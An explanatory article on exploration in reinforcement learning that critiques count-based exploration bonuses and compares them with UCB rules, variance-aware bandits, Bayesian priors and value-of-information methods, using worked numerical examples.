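# Why visit-count uncertainty can mislead an agent: novelty, reduced uncertainty and wasted exploration in reinforcement learning

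## Why would an agent try what it has rarely tried?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an *environment* and receives a number, the *reward*, after each action. It sees only the results of the actions it takes, not which action would have been best, and from these results it must learn to collect as much reward as possible over time. It repeatedly has to choose between an action that has brought high reward and one it knows little about. Many algorithms guide this choice by counting how often the agent has taken each action and steering it toward those with low counts. The usual defence is that a rarely tried action brings either reward or knowledge, so the agent benefits either way.

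### States, actions and values

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, follows an agent through three steps. The agent starts in a *state*, meaning the situation it is in, numbered 65, where it can take any of four actions. It takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and lands in state 15. There it takes action 1, loses 4 units and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time receives 5 units and lands in state 44. The same action in the same state can therefore have different outcomes. The survey assumes that the probabilities of these outcomes stay fixed, so the agent can learn them by repeating the action, but not from a single try.

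The standard mathematical model of this setting is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the expected reward for each such move, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and reward are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Murphy (2024), in an overview also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17.

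A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns an action to every state, or a probability to every action in every state. The *action value* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ now and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\,\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$, the later terms are the rewards on the steps after it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. If the agent knew the action values of the best possible policy, it could take the highest-valued action in every state and would not need to explore. But it knows neither the probabilities nor the rewards, so it has to use estimates, $\hat{Q}(s,a)$, whose accuracy is limited by its experience.

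Deciding whether to try a rarely tried action is difficult even when there is only one state. In the *multi-armed bandit* problem, an agent has a fixed number of pulls to use on several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Pulls are free, so the agent loses only when it uses a pull on one machine and another would have paid more.

### Exploring and exploiting

To *exploit* is to take the action with the highest estimate. To *explore* is to take some other action in order to learn about it. Kaelbling and colleagues describe how an agent that only exploits can go wrong. If the best machine gives poor rewards early on, its estimate can drop below that of a mediocre one. The agent then never tries it again, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. More exploration is sensible in a longer game, because a premature choice does more harm the longer the agent is stuck with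 it.

The simplest remedy is a dose of chance. An *ε-greedy* agent takes the action with the best estimate with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random one. (Authors differ on the small print. In *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, the random pick falls on one of the *other* actions, whereas Murphy draws from all of them, the best included, so that with two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the agent takes the lesser one 5% of the time.)

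*Boltzmann* or *softmax* choice is a little more discerning. It gives every action a probability that rises with its estimate:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\hat{Q}(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\hat{Q}(s,a')/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the agent's choices are. When $T$ is near zero, the agent is almost purely greedy, and when $T$ is high, it picks almost evenly among the actions. Murphy compares the two rules on pairs of actions, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $T = 1$. The Boltzmann agent takes the action with the lower estimate 45% of the time when the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, 12% of the time when they are 4 and 6, and almost never when they are 1 and 9. The ε-greedy agent takes it 5% of the time in all three cases.

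Neither rule accounts for how much the agent already knows, so both treat an estimate of 4 the same way whether it rests on one try or a thousand. An algorithm can track this experience with a *visit count*, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been in state $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken action $a$ there. The count is most commonly used to set an *exploration bonus*, which the algorithm adds to the action's reward or estimated value and which shrinks as the count grows. The agent then greedily picks the action with the highest sum of estimate and bonus.

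The bonus follows a principle called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. An optimistic agent estimates each action's value as favourably as the data allow, then chooses the action with the highest estimate. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the agent starts with very high expectations of every action and gives one up only after strong evidence against it. A count bonus has much the same effect because it favours actions the agent has rarely tried. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, still starts from visit counts and optimism.

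In *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun (1992) divided exploration methods into two families, which he named *undirected* and *directed*. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021), undirected methods use no "exploration-specific knowledge" and generally rely on chance, while directed methods use what the agent knows about its own learning to decide where to explore. ε-greedy and Boltzmann choice are both undirected. Boltzmann choice does use the reward estimates, but it keeps no record of how well-founded they are.

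Visit counts are one of several ways to approximate how much an agent would learn from an action. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller describe the aim of exploration as choosing actions that maximize the expected gain in knowledge. When states are discrete, they suggest approximating this gain by preferring states that the agent has visited less often or less recently, or where its predictions have been badly wrong.

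### The "win-win" argument

Sasikumar (2017) makes the case for trying rare actions in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the Australian National University. In the thesis's example, an agent has taken one action very often in some state, and that action has the highest estimated value. The agent has tried another action only once, and it gave a lower reward. The agent is quite sure about the first action and very unsure about the second. Sasikumar argues that there is a good chance the single try was unlucky and the second action is better. The second action may even be more likely than the first to be the best, especially if the two estimates are close.

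That last claim is stronger than it looks. If there are only these two actions and the agent's beliefs about them are symmetric around its estimates, the action with the lower estimate is more likely to be the worse one, however unsure the agent is. Lopsided beliefs can reverse this, and so can a prior reason to think that untested actions tend to give high rewards. But optimism doesn't depend on the claim. A decent chance that the rare action is better may be enough reason to try it, if the agent has time left to use the discovery.

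If the little-visited regions turn out to hold hardly any reward, Sasikumar argues, the agent still "will have greatly reduced its uncertainty about those regions". It would have learned much less by repeating an action it had already taken many times. Sasikumar therefore calls optimism "a win-win approach for the agent", and says it beats undirected rules such as ε-greedy because the agent avoids actions that bring neither much reward nor much reduction in uncertainty.

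The conference paper from the same project, *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues, 2017), gives a shorter version of the thesis's argument. It leaves out the phrase "win-win" and the remark about regions with little reward, but keeps the comparison with random exploration in nearly the same words. Like the thesis, it cites earlier work by Ian Osband and colleagues for that comparison. Sasikumar co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently support the thesis's argument.

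Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. The agent is more uncertain about an action it has rarely tried than about one it has tried often.
2. Trying the rare action removes more uncertainty than repeating the familiar one.
3. So the agent gains in either case, because it finds reward or it gains knowledge.
4. So steering toward rare actions is more efficient than exploring at random, which spends some of its tries on actions that bring neither.

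Sasikumar calls the visit count an "approximate measure" of uncertainty but uses the word "gains" without qualification, and the argument depends mostly on that word.

### What the knowledge costs

Each time the agent tries a rarely tried action, it gives up the reward it could have collected from the familiar one. The agent is trying to maximise reward, and knowledge helps only if it leads to more reward later. A disappointing try therefore leaves the agent better off only if what it learned later adds more reward than the try gave up. Neither the thesis nor the paper states this premise, but without it "the agent wins" does not follow from "the agent learns a lot".

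An agent can reduce its uncertainty without benefiting from what it learns, as on the last pull of a bandit game. If it spends that pull on a machine it has rarely played, it removes just as much uncertainty as it would with a thousand pulls left, but it has no later pulls in which to use the knowledge. If that machine's expected payout is lower than the familiar one's, the agent loses the difference in expected winnings.

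Such losses are measured by *regret*, the reward an agent gives up by having to learn, compared with an agent that acted optimally from the beginning. Regret includes the loss from every poor pull, whatever the agent learned from it. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that for bandits an optimistic rule attains the best possible rate of regret. So the missing premise does not prove that optimistic algorithms fail. An optimistic agent adds the bonus to an estimate of the action's reward, and a low enough estimate will outweigh the bonus as it shrinks. The verbal argument leaves this out. Its phrase "neither large rewards nor large reductions in uncertainty" rules out only actions that are useless on both counts, so it allows an action with terrible rewards as long as there is plenty to learn about it.

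Thrun and Moller trained a simulated robot to get around an obstacle, using a network that estimated how inaccurate the robot's model of the world was in each region. The robot headed for the inaccurate regions, but a second mechanism switched it between exploring and exploiting according to the expected costs and the expected gain in knowledge. It crashed on about 4,000 of 15,000 training runs, while a robot exploring at random crashed on 9,993 of 10,000. This large difference cannot be due entirely to seeking out the unfamiliar, since the robot also took the consequences of a crash into account. Thrun and Moller caution that their method tends to explore more or less everything. Many problems are too large for that, so the method would need a way to stop exploring regions irrelevant to the task.

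For example, an agent might face a bandit with three actions. It has taken the first so often that it knows the average reward is 0.9. It has tried the second and third only once each. Its beliefs about their average rewards are normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 0.2, centred on 0.8 for the second action and 0.3 for the third. The agent therefore believes there is about a two-thirds chance that the second action's average lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and the same chance that the third's lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

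An ε-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that explores by picking at random from all three actions would try each of the two uncertain ones about 3.3% of the time. A Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 0.1 would take the familiar action 73% of the time, the action with an estimated value of 0.8 27% of the time, and the one with an estimated value of 0.3 about 0.2% of the time. It chooses between the two uncertain actions by their estimated values and takes no account of their uncertainty.

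Both uncertain actions have been tried once, so any count-based formula gives them the same bonus. An agent that adds the bonus to its estimates will still rank the 0.8 action above the 0.3 action, because the estimates differ. But the bonus is supposed to reflect how much the agent could gain by learning more, and it is the same for both actions even though the 0.8 action may well turn out better than the familiar one, while the 0.3 action would have to yield three times its estimate just to match it.

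## How much uncertainty does one more visit remove?

The "win-win" argument begins by claiming that the agent is more uncertain about the rarely tried action and that trying it removes more uncertainty. Both claims are statistical, and a short calculation supports them under certain conditions.

Suppose an action has a fixed average reward $\mu$, and each trial returns $\mu$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The agent estimates $\mu$ by averaging the rewards it has received. If its $n$ trials are independent, their noise partly cancels, and the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/n$. The square root of this, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, is the *standard error*, roughly how far the average typically lies from $\mu$. One more trial brings the variance down to $\sigma^2/(n+1)$, so it removes

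$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}-\frac{\sigma^2}{n+1}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n(n+1)}$$

For an action with one trial behind it, that comes to $0.5\sigma^2$. For an action with 100 trials it is $\sigma^2/10{,}100$, or about $0.0001\sigma^2$. The rare action's next trial therefore removes 5,050 times as much variance. (Only the error in the average shrinks. The noise in each single reward stays as large as ever.)

One more trial removes far more uncertainty for the rare action than for the familiar one, but the ratio depends on how we measure uncertainty. It is 5,050 for variance and roughly 590 for standard error. The next trial reduces the standard error by $0.29\sigma$ for the rare action and by about $0.0005\sigma$ for the familiar one.

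### From variance to a bonus

An agent usually doesn't know $\sigma^2$. If it knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can use *Hoeffding's inequality* instead, which limits the chance that an average of $n$ trials, $\bar r$, misses the true mean by $w$ or more:

$$P\left(|\bar r-\mu|\ge w\right)\le 2e^{-2nw^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable chance of error, $\delta$, and solving for $w$ gives the half-width of a confidence interval:

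$$w=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the agent needs four times as many trials to halve it. With $\delta=0.05$, the width is 0.14 after 100 trials. After one trial it is 1.36, which is more than the range of possible rewards, so one trial can't rule out any possible mean reward.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this kind of interval into a rule for bandits called UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The agent plays every machine once. After that it always plays the machine with the highest value of

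$$\hat{Q}(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where $t$ is the total number of plays so far. With this width, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of error of at most $t^{-4}$, so the interval becomes safer as the game goes on. The logarithm also means that a neglected machine's bonus creeps upward while the agent plays the others. After 101 plays, a machine with one play has a bonus of 3.04 and a machine with 100 plays has a bonus of 0.30. No reward exceeds 1, so the agent will play the rare machine next even if its only payout was zero.

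In a Markov decision process, an action also leads to another state, where there may be more to learn. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, handle this with an algorithm called MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus). It keeps the average observed reward $\hat R(s,a)$ and the observed frequency $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each next state, and solves

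$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a')$$

This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of acting now in terms of values one step later. Because $\tilde Q$ appears on both sides, the bonus for an action also raises the value of earlier actions that lead to it. If $\gamma=0.9$ and the agent is certain to reach a bonus of 1 in three steps, the bonus adds about 0.73 to the value of that route. The agent can therefore plan several steps ahead to reach a rarely tried action, whereas a bandit rule can only compare the actions available now.

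The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. In Strehl and Littman's proof it is

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S||A|m/\delta)}{2}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $m$ is the number of trials of each action that the algorithm uses before it ignores further data. This is Hoeffding's width again, with two changes. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ stretches it from a single reward to the largest possible total of discounted rewards, and the logarithm spreads the chance of error over every interval the algorithm computes. The result can be enormous. With 100 states, four actions, $m=1{,}000$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.1$, $\beta$ is about 282, although no policy in such a problem can be worth more than 100. Martin and colleagues, whose bonus has the same form, treat $\beta$ as a free parameter. An experimenter who tunes it by hand keeps the $1/\sqrt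 N$ shape but gives up the guarantee that the estimate plus the bonus is at least the true value.

The shape itself has a theoretical defence. Kolter and Ng's *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* proposed a bonus that falls as $1/n$, but it also proved a theorem about the risk of such a fast decline, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out. If a bonus is never larger than $\beta/n^p$ with $p>1/2$, there is some environment in which the agent has a substantial chance of acting badly for more steps than any polynomial in the size of the problem and the required accuracy. (Amin and colleagues print the condition the wrong way round, as $p\le 1/2$, which would rule out MBIE-EB.) Kolter and Ng's algorithm can use the faster decline because it aims to match an ideal agent that starts from the same prior beliefs, and such an agent may sensibly give up on an action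 early.

### When a count measures uncertainty

Both bonuses rank actions by $N$ and nothing else. That ranking matches the agent's actual uncertainty under four conditions:

- the outcomes of every action are equally noisy;
- the environment stays fixed;
- the agent started out knowing about as much about one action as about another;
- trying one action teaches it nothing about the rest.

Authors seldom state these assumptions. *Count Counts* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, cites "standard concentration inequalities" for the claim that the variance of a mean-reward estimate is inversely proportional to the number of visits to a state. This holds for any single state with steady noise. Comparing two states by their counts also requires the constant of proportionality, $\sigma^2$, to be the same in both.

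The agent chooses its own trials, so they may not be independent, but this causes less trouble than one might expect. Strehl and Littman describe a subtle way in which successive samples of the same action can fail to be independent, then show that their bounds still hold. Auer and colleagues need only assume that a machine's expected payout doesn't depend on its earlier payouts.

### Unequal noise

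Take an action whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01, and suppose the agent has tried it once. Its standard error is 0.01. Another action has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent has tried it 100 times, so its standard error is $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. The familiar action is ten times as uncertain as the rare one, yet a count-based rule gives it a tenth of the bonus. (Rewards this noisy need a range wider than 0 to 1, but widening the range scales both bonuses equally.)

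The claim about the next trial is also wrong. One more trial of the familiar action removes $1/10{,}100$, or about 0.0001, of variance, while one more trial of the rare action removes $0.0001/2=0.00005$, about half as much.

One could defend counts by measuring information instead of variance. Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, use the information gain $\log(1+\sigma_t^2/\rho^2)$, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the agent's current belief about an action and $\rho^2$ is the variance of the noise. An agent with no prior knowledge has $\sigma_t^2=\rho^2/n$ after $n$ trials, so its gain is $\log(1+1/n)$. The noise variance cancels, so the gain depends only on the count, and one more trial of the rare action yields about 70 times as much information as one more trial of the familiar one.

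The two measures disagree because information gain depends on the proportion by which variance falls. One more trial of the rare action halves its variance, while one more trial of the familiar action cuts its variance by 1%. But half of a tiny variance can be less than 1% of a large one, and if the agent is choosing between actions whose averages differ by about 0.1, an error of 0.01 hardly matters. So the claim holds if uncertainty is measured by information, but equal amounts of information can then concern very different amounts of reward.

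Hoeffding's inequality isn't wrong about the quiet action. It holds for any rewards within the stated range, so it has to allow for the noisiest ones, and for a quiet action the interval is much wider than it needs to be. The obvious repair is to estimate the noise. Auer and colleagues do this in a variant called UCB1-Tuned, whose bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}\min\left\{\frac14,\;V(a)\right\}},\qquad V(a)=\hat\sigma^2(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

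Here $\hat\sigma^2(a)$ is the variance of the rewards seen so far, and $1/4$ is the largest variance possible for a payout of 0 or 1. $V$ needs the extra term because the sample variance of a few rewards can understate the true variance. A single reward, for example, has a sample variance of zero however noisy its source.

That caution limits how much the repair helps with rarely tried actions. After 1,000 plays, $V$ cannot drop below $1/4$ until the agent has tried the action more than 221 times, even if every payout was identical. Until then, the rule treats the action as if it were as noisy as possible. In the example above, the agent could not learn from a single trial that the noise was only 0.01, so it would have to know that beforehand.

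UCB1-Tuned did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of Auer and colleagues' experiments, but they could not prove a limit on its regret. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009), in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*, analysed a related rule, UCB-V. With its parameters set to 1, its bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2(a)\ln t}{N(a)}}+\frac{3\ln t}{N(a)}$$

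The first term shrinks when the observed rewards vary little, and the second guards against underestimating the variance when there have been few trials. UCB-V has a proven regret bound that depends on each action's true variance. But intervals of this kind tend to be conservative in practice, according to *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain* (2023).

Wolf (2025), in *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms*, compared these rules on pairs of machines that pay either 0 or 1. Each test ran for a million plays, and Wolf averaged the regret over 100 runs:

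| Chance of a payout on each machine | UCB1 | UCB-V | UCB1-Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 238.17 | 109.93 | 30.67 |
| 0.895 and 0.9 | 1,127.17 | 346.58 | 212.21 |
| 0.89 and 0.895 | 1,172.57 | 367.65 | 226.09 |

The differences are large, but we can learn little from them about unequal noise. Wolf presents the last pair as a high-variance test, yet its machines have variances of 0.098 and 0.094, against 0.094 and 0.090 for the pair above it. The machines within each pair are almost equally noisy, so an algorithm gains little by distinguishing them by their noise. A simpler explanation is that UCB1-Tuned explores less. UCB1's bonus is 2.8 times as large even when UCB1-Tuned assumes the highest possible variance.

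Other researchers have applied the idea to Markov decision processes, where the agent must also estimate transitions. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) uses the observed variance of rewards and transitions to narrow the set of environments the agent considers plausible.

Accounting for noise correctly still doesn't make an agent prefer informative trials. Kirschner and Krause take a bandit and add a noisier copy of every action, with the same average reward. An agent would learn faster by always choosing the less noisy copy. But an agent using a UCB rule doesn't favor that copy, even if its confidence intervals take the noise into account, because it ranks actions by how good they might be. The same is true of an agent using Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of values from its beliefs and takes the action that is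 best under those values.

### When the environment changes

A count never goes down, so a count-based bonus treats old evidence the same as new evidence. If an action's average reward drifts randomly, adding variance $d$ at each time step, then an estimate from $n$ trials has a variance of about $\sigma^2/n+d\tau$ after $\tau$ steps without a new trial. With $\sigma^2=1$, $n=100$ and $d=0.0001$, the variance doubles after 100 such steps, while the count stays at 100.

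The Dyna-Q+ algorithm of 1990 uses a bonus based on time instead. Martin and colleagues believe it was the first algorithm to use an exploration bonus in a Markov decision process. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes an agent that learns a model of its environment and rehearses ten imagined steps for every real one. In the notation of Machado's lecture slides, the agent replaces the reward $r$ with

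$$r+\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of time steps since it last really tried that action in that state, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The square root suits the drifting case, since the part of the standard error that comes from drift is $\sqrt{d\tau}$.

Sutton tested the bonus in two mazes that changed partway through. In one, a short path to the goal closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. The agent found the new path after about 800 steps with or without the bonus. In the other, the agent had 3,000 steps to learn a long path before a shortcut opened, and the long path stayed open. Only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut. The difference makes sense because a blocked path no longer leads to reward, so the agent lowers its estimates and looks elsewhere, whereas a shortcut it hasn't noticed doesn't change the rewards it receives.

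The bonus lowers the agent's reward in a maze that never changes. Before the shortcut opened, the Dyna-Q+ agent earned reward at a slightly lower rate than the agent without the bonus, because it kept rechecking old actions. Sutton expected it to fall behind eventually in any static environment, and suggested adjusting the constant to how changeable the environment is. Recency is also a poor guide to how much evidence the agent has. Two actions last tried 50 steps ago get the same bonus, even if the agent has tried one of them once and the other a thousand times.

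### Prior knowledge and shared lessons

An agent may know a good deal about an action before trying it. Bayesian methods represent this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible average rewards, and update it after each trial to get a *posterior*. If the prior and the noise are both normal and the prior has variance $v_0$, the prior is worth $n_0=\sigma^2/v_0$ imaginary trials, and the posterior variance after $n$ real ones is

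$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_0+n}$$

Suppose the agent has tried two actions once each. Beforehand, it knew practically nothing about the first, while its prior for the second carried as much information as 99 trials. The variances are now $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^2/100$, so one more trial of the first action removes 5,050 times as much variance as one more trial of the second. This is the same ratio as at the start of this section, even though the two visit counts are now equal.

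*EUBRL* (2025) applies the same idea to where an action leads. Its prior gives each possible next state $k$ a number of imaginary visits $\alpha_k$, which add up to $\alpha_0$. If $n_k$ of the agent's $n$ trials have led to state $k$, the agent puts the chance of landing there at $p_k=(\alpha_k+n_k)/(\alpha_0+n)$, and its uncertainty about the transition is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0+n+1}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

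How much uncertainty one more visit removes depends on the outcomes so far as well as the number of trials. With two possible next states, one imaginary visit to each and 100 trials, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.0049 if the outcomes split evenly and 0.00019, about 26 times less, if they were all the same. In general, the uncertainty after $n$ trials shrinks at a rate between $1/n$ and $1/n^2$, up to constant factors.

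A posterior can therefore handle both unequal noise and unequal prior knowledge, but only if the designer chooses a reasonable prior and the right noise model. An overconfident prior makes the agent stop exploring too early. Kolter and Ng also call the exact Bayesian solution intractable in all but very restricted cases, so they approximate it with a bonus.

Visit counts are most misleading when trying one action also gives the agent information about others. Kirschner and Krause describe a bandit in which every action's average reward is a weighted sum of the same $d$ unknown numbers. They add $d$ actions that each reveal one of these numbers almost without noise but are never the best choice. With ten unknown numbers and a million actions, ten trials would be enough to work out nearly every action's average. Almost all the visit counts would still be zero, so a count-based bonus would be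 at its maximum for actions the agent already understood. Standard UCB rules and Thompson sampling make a different mistake by never taking the ten revealing actions, since none of them could be the best.

Researchers who try to measure uncertainty more directly sometimes return to counts. One common method trains several estimators of the same value and treats their disagreement as the agent's uncertainty. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) found that this disagreement had shrunk to about $10^{-7}$. The paper attributes this to the estimators learning from shared targets, which makes them alike even if the agent still has plenty to learn. Its exploration reward uses a count-based term that falls as $1/N$ once the visit count $N$ is large.

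## When is reduced uncertainty worth its cost?

Even an agent that measured its uncertainty perfectly would have to decide whether reducing it was worth giving up some reward. Decision theory measures the benefit with the *value of information*, which is how much an observation is expected to improve later decisions.

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) explains the value of information with the example of a company that bids for a building contract and could pay a spy to find out the lowest rival bid. Suppose the work would cost the company 60, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 80 or 120. A bid just under 80 always wins and earns about 20. A bid just under 120 wins half the time and earns about 60 when it does, so the company can expect an average of 30 without the spy. With the spy, it always bids just under its rival and earns 20 or 60, for an average of 40,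 so the information is worth 10.

Now suppose the work would cost 130. The company is as uncertain about the rival bid as before, but it would stay out of the auction whatever the spy told it. The information is now worth nothing, because it couldn't change what the company does.

### The gain from knowing an action's value

*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) brought this idea to reinforcement learning. Ordinary Q-learning stores one estimate of each action's value and adjusts it after every step. The Bayesian version stores a probability distribution for each action's value, so the agent also tracks how far each estimate might be wrong.

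They start by asking what the agent would gain if it learned an action's true value exactly. Call the action with the highest expected value $a_1$, and write $m_1$ for that value and $m_2$ for the second-highest. The knowledge changes the agent's choice in only two cases. Either an action that looked inferior turns out to be worth more than $m_1$, or $a_1$ itself turns out to be worth less than $m_2$. If the true value of action $a$ is $x$, the gain is therefore

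$$\text{Gain}_a(x)=\begin{cases}x-m_1 & \text{if } a\ne a_1 \text{ and } x>m_1\\ m_2-x & \text{if } a=a_1 \text{ and } x<m_2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent doesn't know $x$ in advance, so it averages the gain over its beliefs, $p_a(x)$. This gives the *value of perfect information*:

$$\text{VPI}(a)=\int \text{Gain}_a(x)\,p_a(x)\,dx$$

The expected loss from trying the action is $m_1$ minus the action's own expected value. Dearden and colleagues' agent takes the action with the largest VPI minus this loss, which is the same as adding each action's VPI to its expected value and picking the highest sum. VPI thus works like an exploration bonus, but it depends on how the action compares with the other actions. In their experiments, VPI did better than every other exploration method.

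They also compared it with what is now usually called Thompson sampling. They drew two pairs of beliefs in which the second action had a 0.6 chance of being the better one. Thompson sampling would choose that action 60% of the time in both cases, although its possible advantage was much larger in one of them.

### The three-action bandit, solved

The same formula settles the three-action bandit from the first section, with its familiar action at 0.9 and two barely tried ones at 0.8 and 0.3. For an action that isn't the current favourite, a normal belief with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ gives

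$$\text{VPI}=s\left[\varphi(z)-z\,(1-\Phi(z))\right],\qquad z=\frac{m_1-m}{s}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $1-\Phi(z)$ is the area to the right of $z$. The distance $z$ is 0.5 for the 0.8 action and 3 for the 0.3 action.

| | 0.8 action | 0.3 action |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of belief | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that it beats 0.9 | 31% | 0.13% |
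| Expected gain per later step | 0.040 | 0.000076 |
| Expected cost of one trial | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Later steps needed to break even | about 3 | about 7,900 |

The agent collects the gain on every later step, so a trial is worthwhile if enough steps remain. Learning the 0.8 action's value is worthwhile in almost any game, but learning the 0.3 action's value is worthwhile only in a very long one, even though the agent has tried both equally often and is equally uncertain about them. If the agent had tried the familiar action 100 times, UCB1 would try both of the others again before going back to it.

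These break-even points are too low, because one real trial gives the agent less information than exact knowledge would. Suppose each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, which fits the agent's beliefs if it knew almost nothing before its first try. A second try then halves the variance of its belief. For the 0.8 action, the expected gain from that try is about 0.020 per later step, so the break-even point rises from about 3 steps to about 5. For the 0.3 action, the gain drops to 0.00000034 and the break-even point rises to about 1.8 million steps, because a single noisy reward will hardly ever lift the estimate from 0.3 to above 0.9.

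### Looking one trial ahead

The last calculation is an instance of the *knowledge gradient*. This rule values a trial by how much it should raise the agent's best estimate:

$$v_a=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} m'_{a'}\;\middle|\;\text{try } a\right]-\max_{a'} m_{a'}$$

Here $m_{a'}$ is the expected reward of action $a'$ now and $m'_{a'}$ is what it will be after the trial. The agent multiplies $v_a$ by the number of steps left after this one, adds the action's expected reward and takes the action with the highest total. On the last step the multiplier is zero, so the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. A count bonus has no term for the time remaining.

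*The Knowledge Gradient Algorithm for a General Class of Online Learning Problems* found the rule competitive with the best-known approximation to the optimal policy in classic bandit problems. The rule beat many others when the agent's beliefs about different actions were correlated, because it then takes into account the information that trying one action gives about the others.

This calculation considers only one trial ahead. Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give a case in which an agent that uses it never learns. One action gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 1/2 and otherwise gives nothing. The other gives the same reward with probability 3/4 or 1/4, and the agent assigns probability $p_0$ to the 3/4 case. If $p_0$ is 1/4, the unknown action's expected reward is 0.375. One success would raise that estimate to 0.5, which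 only ties with the known action. No single result can change the agent's choice, so $v_a$ is zero. The agent takes the known action, learns nothing from it, and faces the same calculation on the next step. On average it loses $p_0/4$ per step, or about 62 over 1,000 steps.

Two trials would be enough to change which action the agent prefers. If both give a reward, which has a probability of 0.1875, the unknown action's expected reward rises to 0.625. The plan is to try it once, and again only if the first trial gives a reward. The first trial lowers expected reward by 0.125, and the second doesn't lower it because the actions are tied by then. The expected gain is 0.023 per later step, so the plan makes up for the loss within six later steps.

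The same thing happens with the 0.3 action. Two trials planned together are worth about 14 times as much as one. Among plans with a fixed number of trials, those with five or six break even soonest, after about 120,000 later steps instead of 1.8 million. An agent that could stop after a discouraging result would do better still. In economists' terms, the value of information isn't concave, because extra trials can be worth more than the first. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* concludes that an agent with a limited number of trials and many identical alternatives is often better off ignoring some of them than spreading its trials evenly. A rule that always tries the alternative with the lowest count would spread them evenly.

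### The ideal that agents approximate

The complete answer is to plan over every later trial and choice at once. A *Bayes-optimal* agent does this by treating its beliefs as part of its state, so an action changes those beliefs as well as bringing a reward. The agent picks the course of action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no bonus, because the plan already includes how it will use what it learns. In the example above, it would find the two-trial plan whenever enough steps remained.

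Such planning is rarely possible. With three actions and two possible outcomes each, there are six branches at every step and over 60 million histories after ten steps. An agent can merge histories that leave it with the same beliefs, but Russo and Van Roy note that even storing the optimal policy is generally infeasible. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (2005) simulates only part of the tree and uses the agent's beliefs to choose which actions to follow. It improved on the one-step rule based on VPI by looking further ahead.

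### Regret per unit of information

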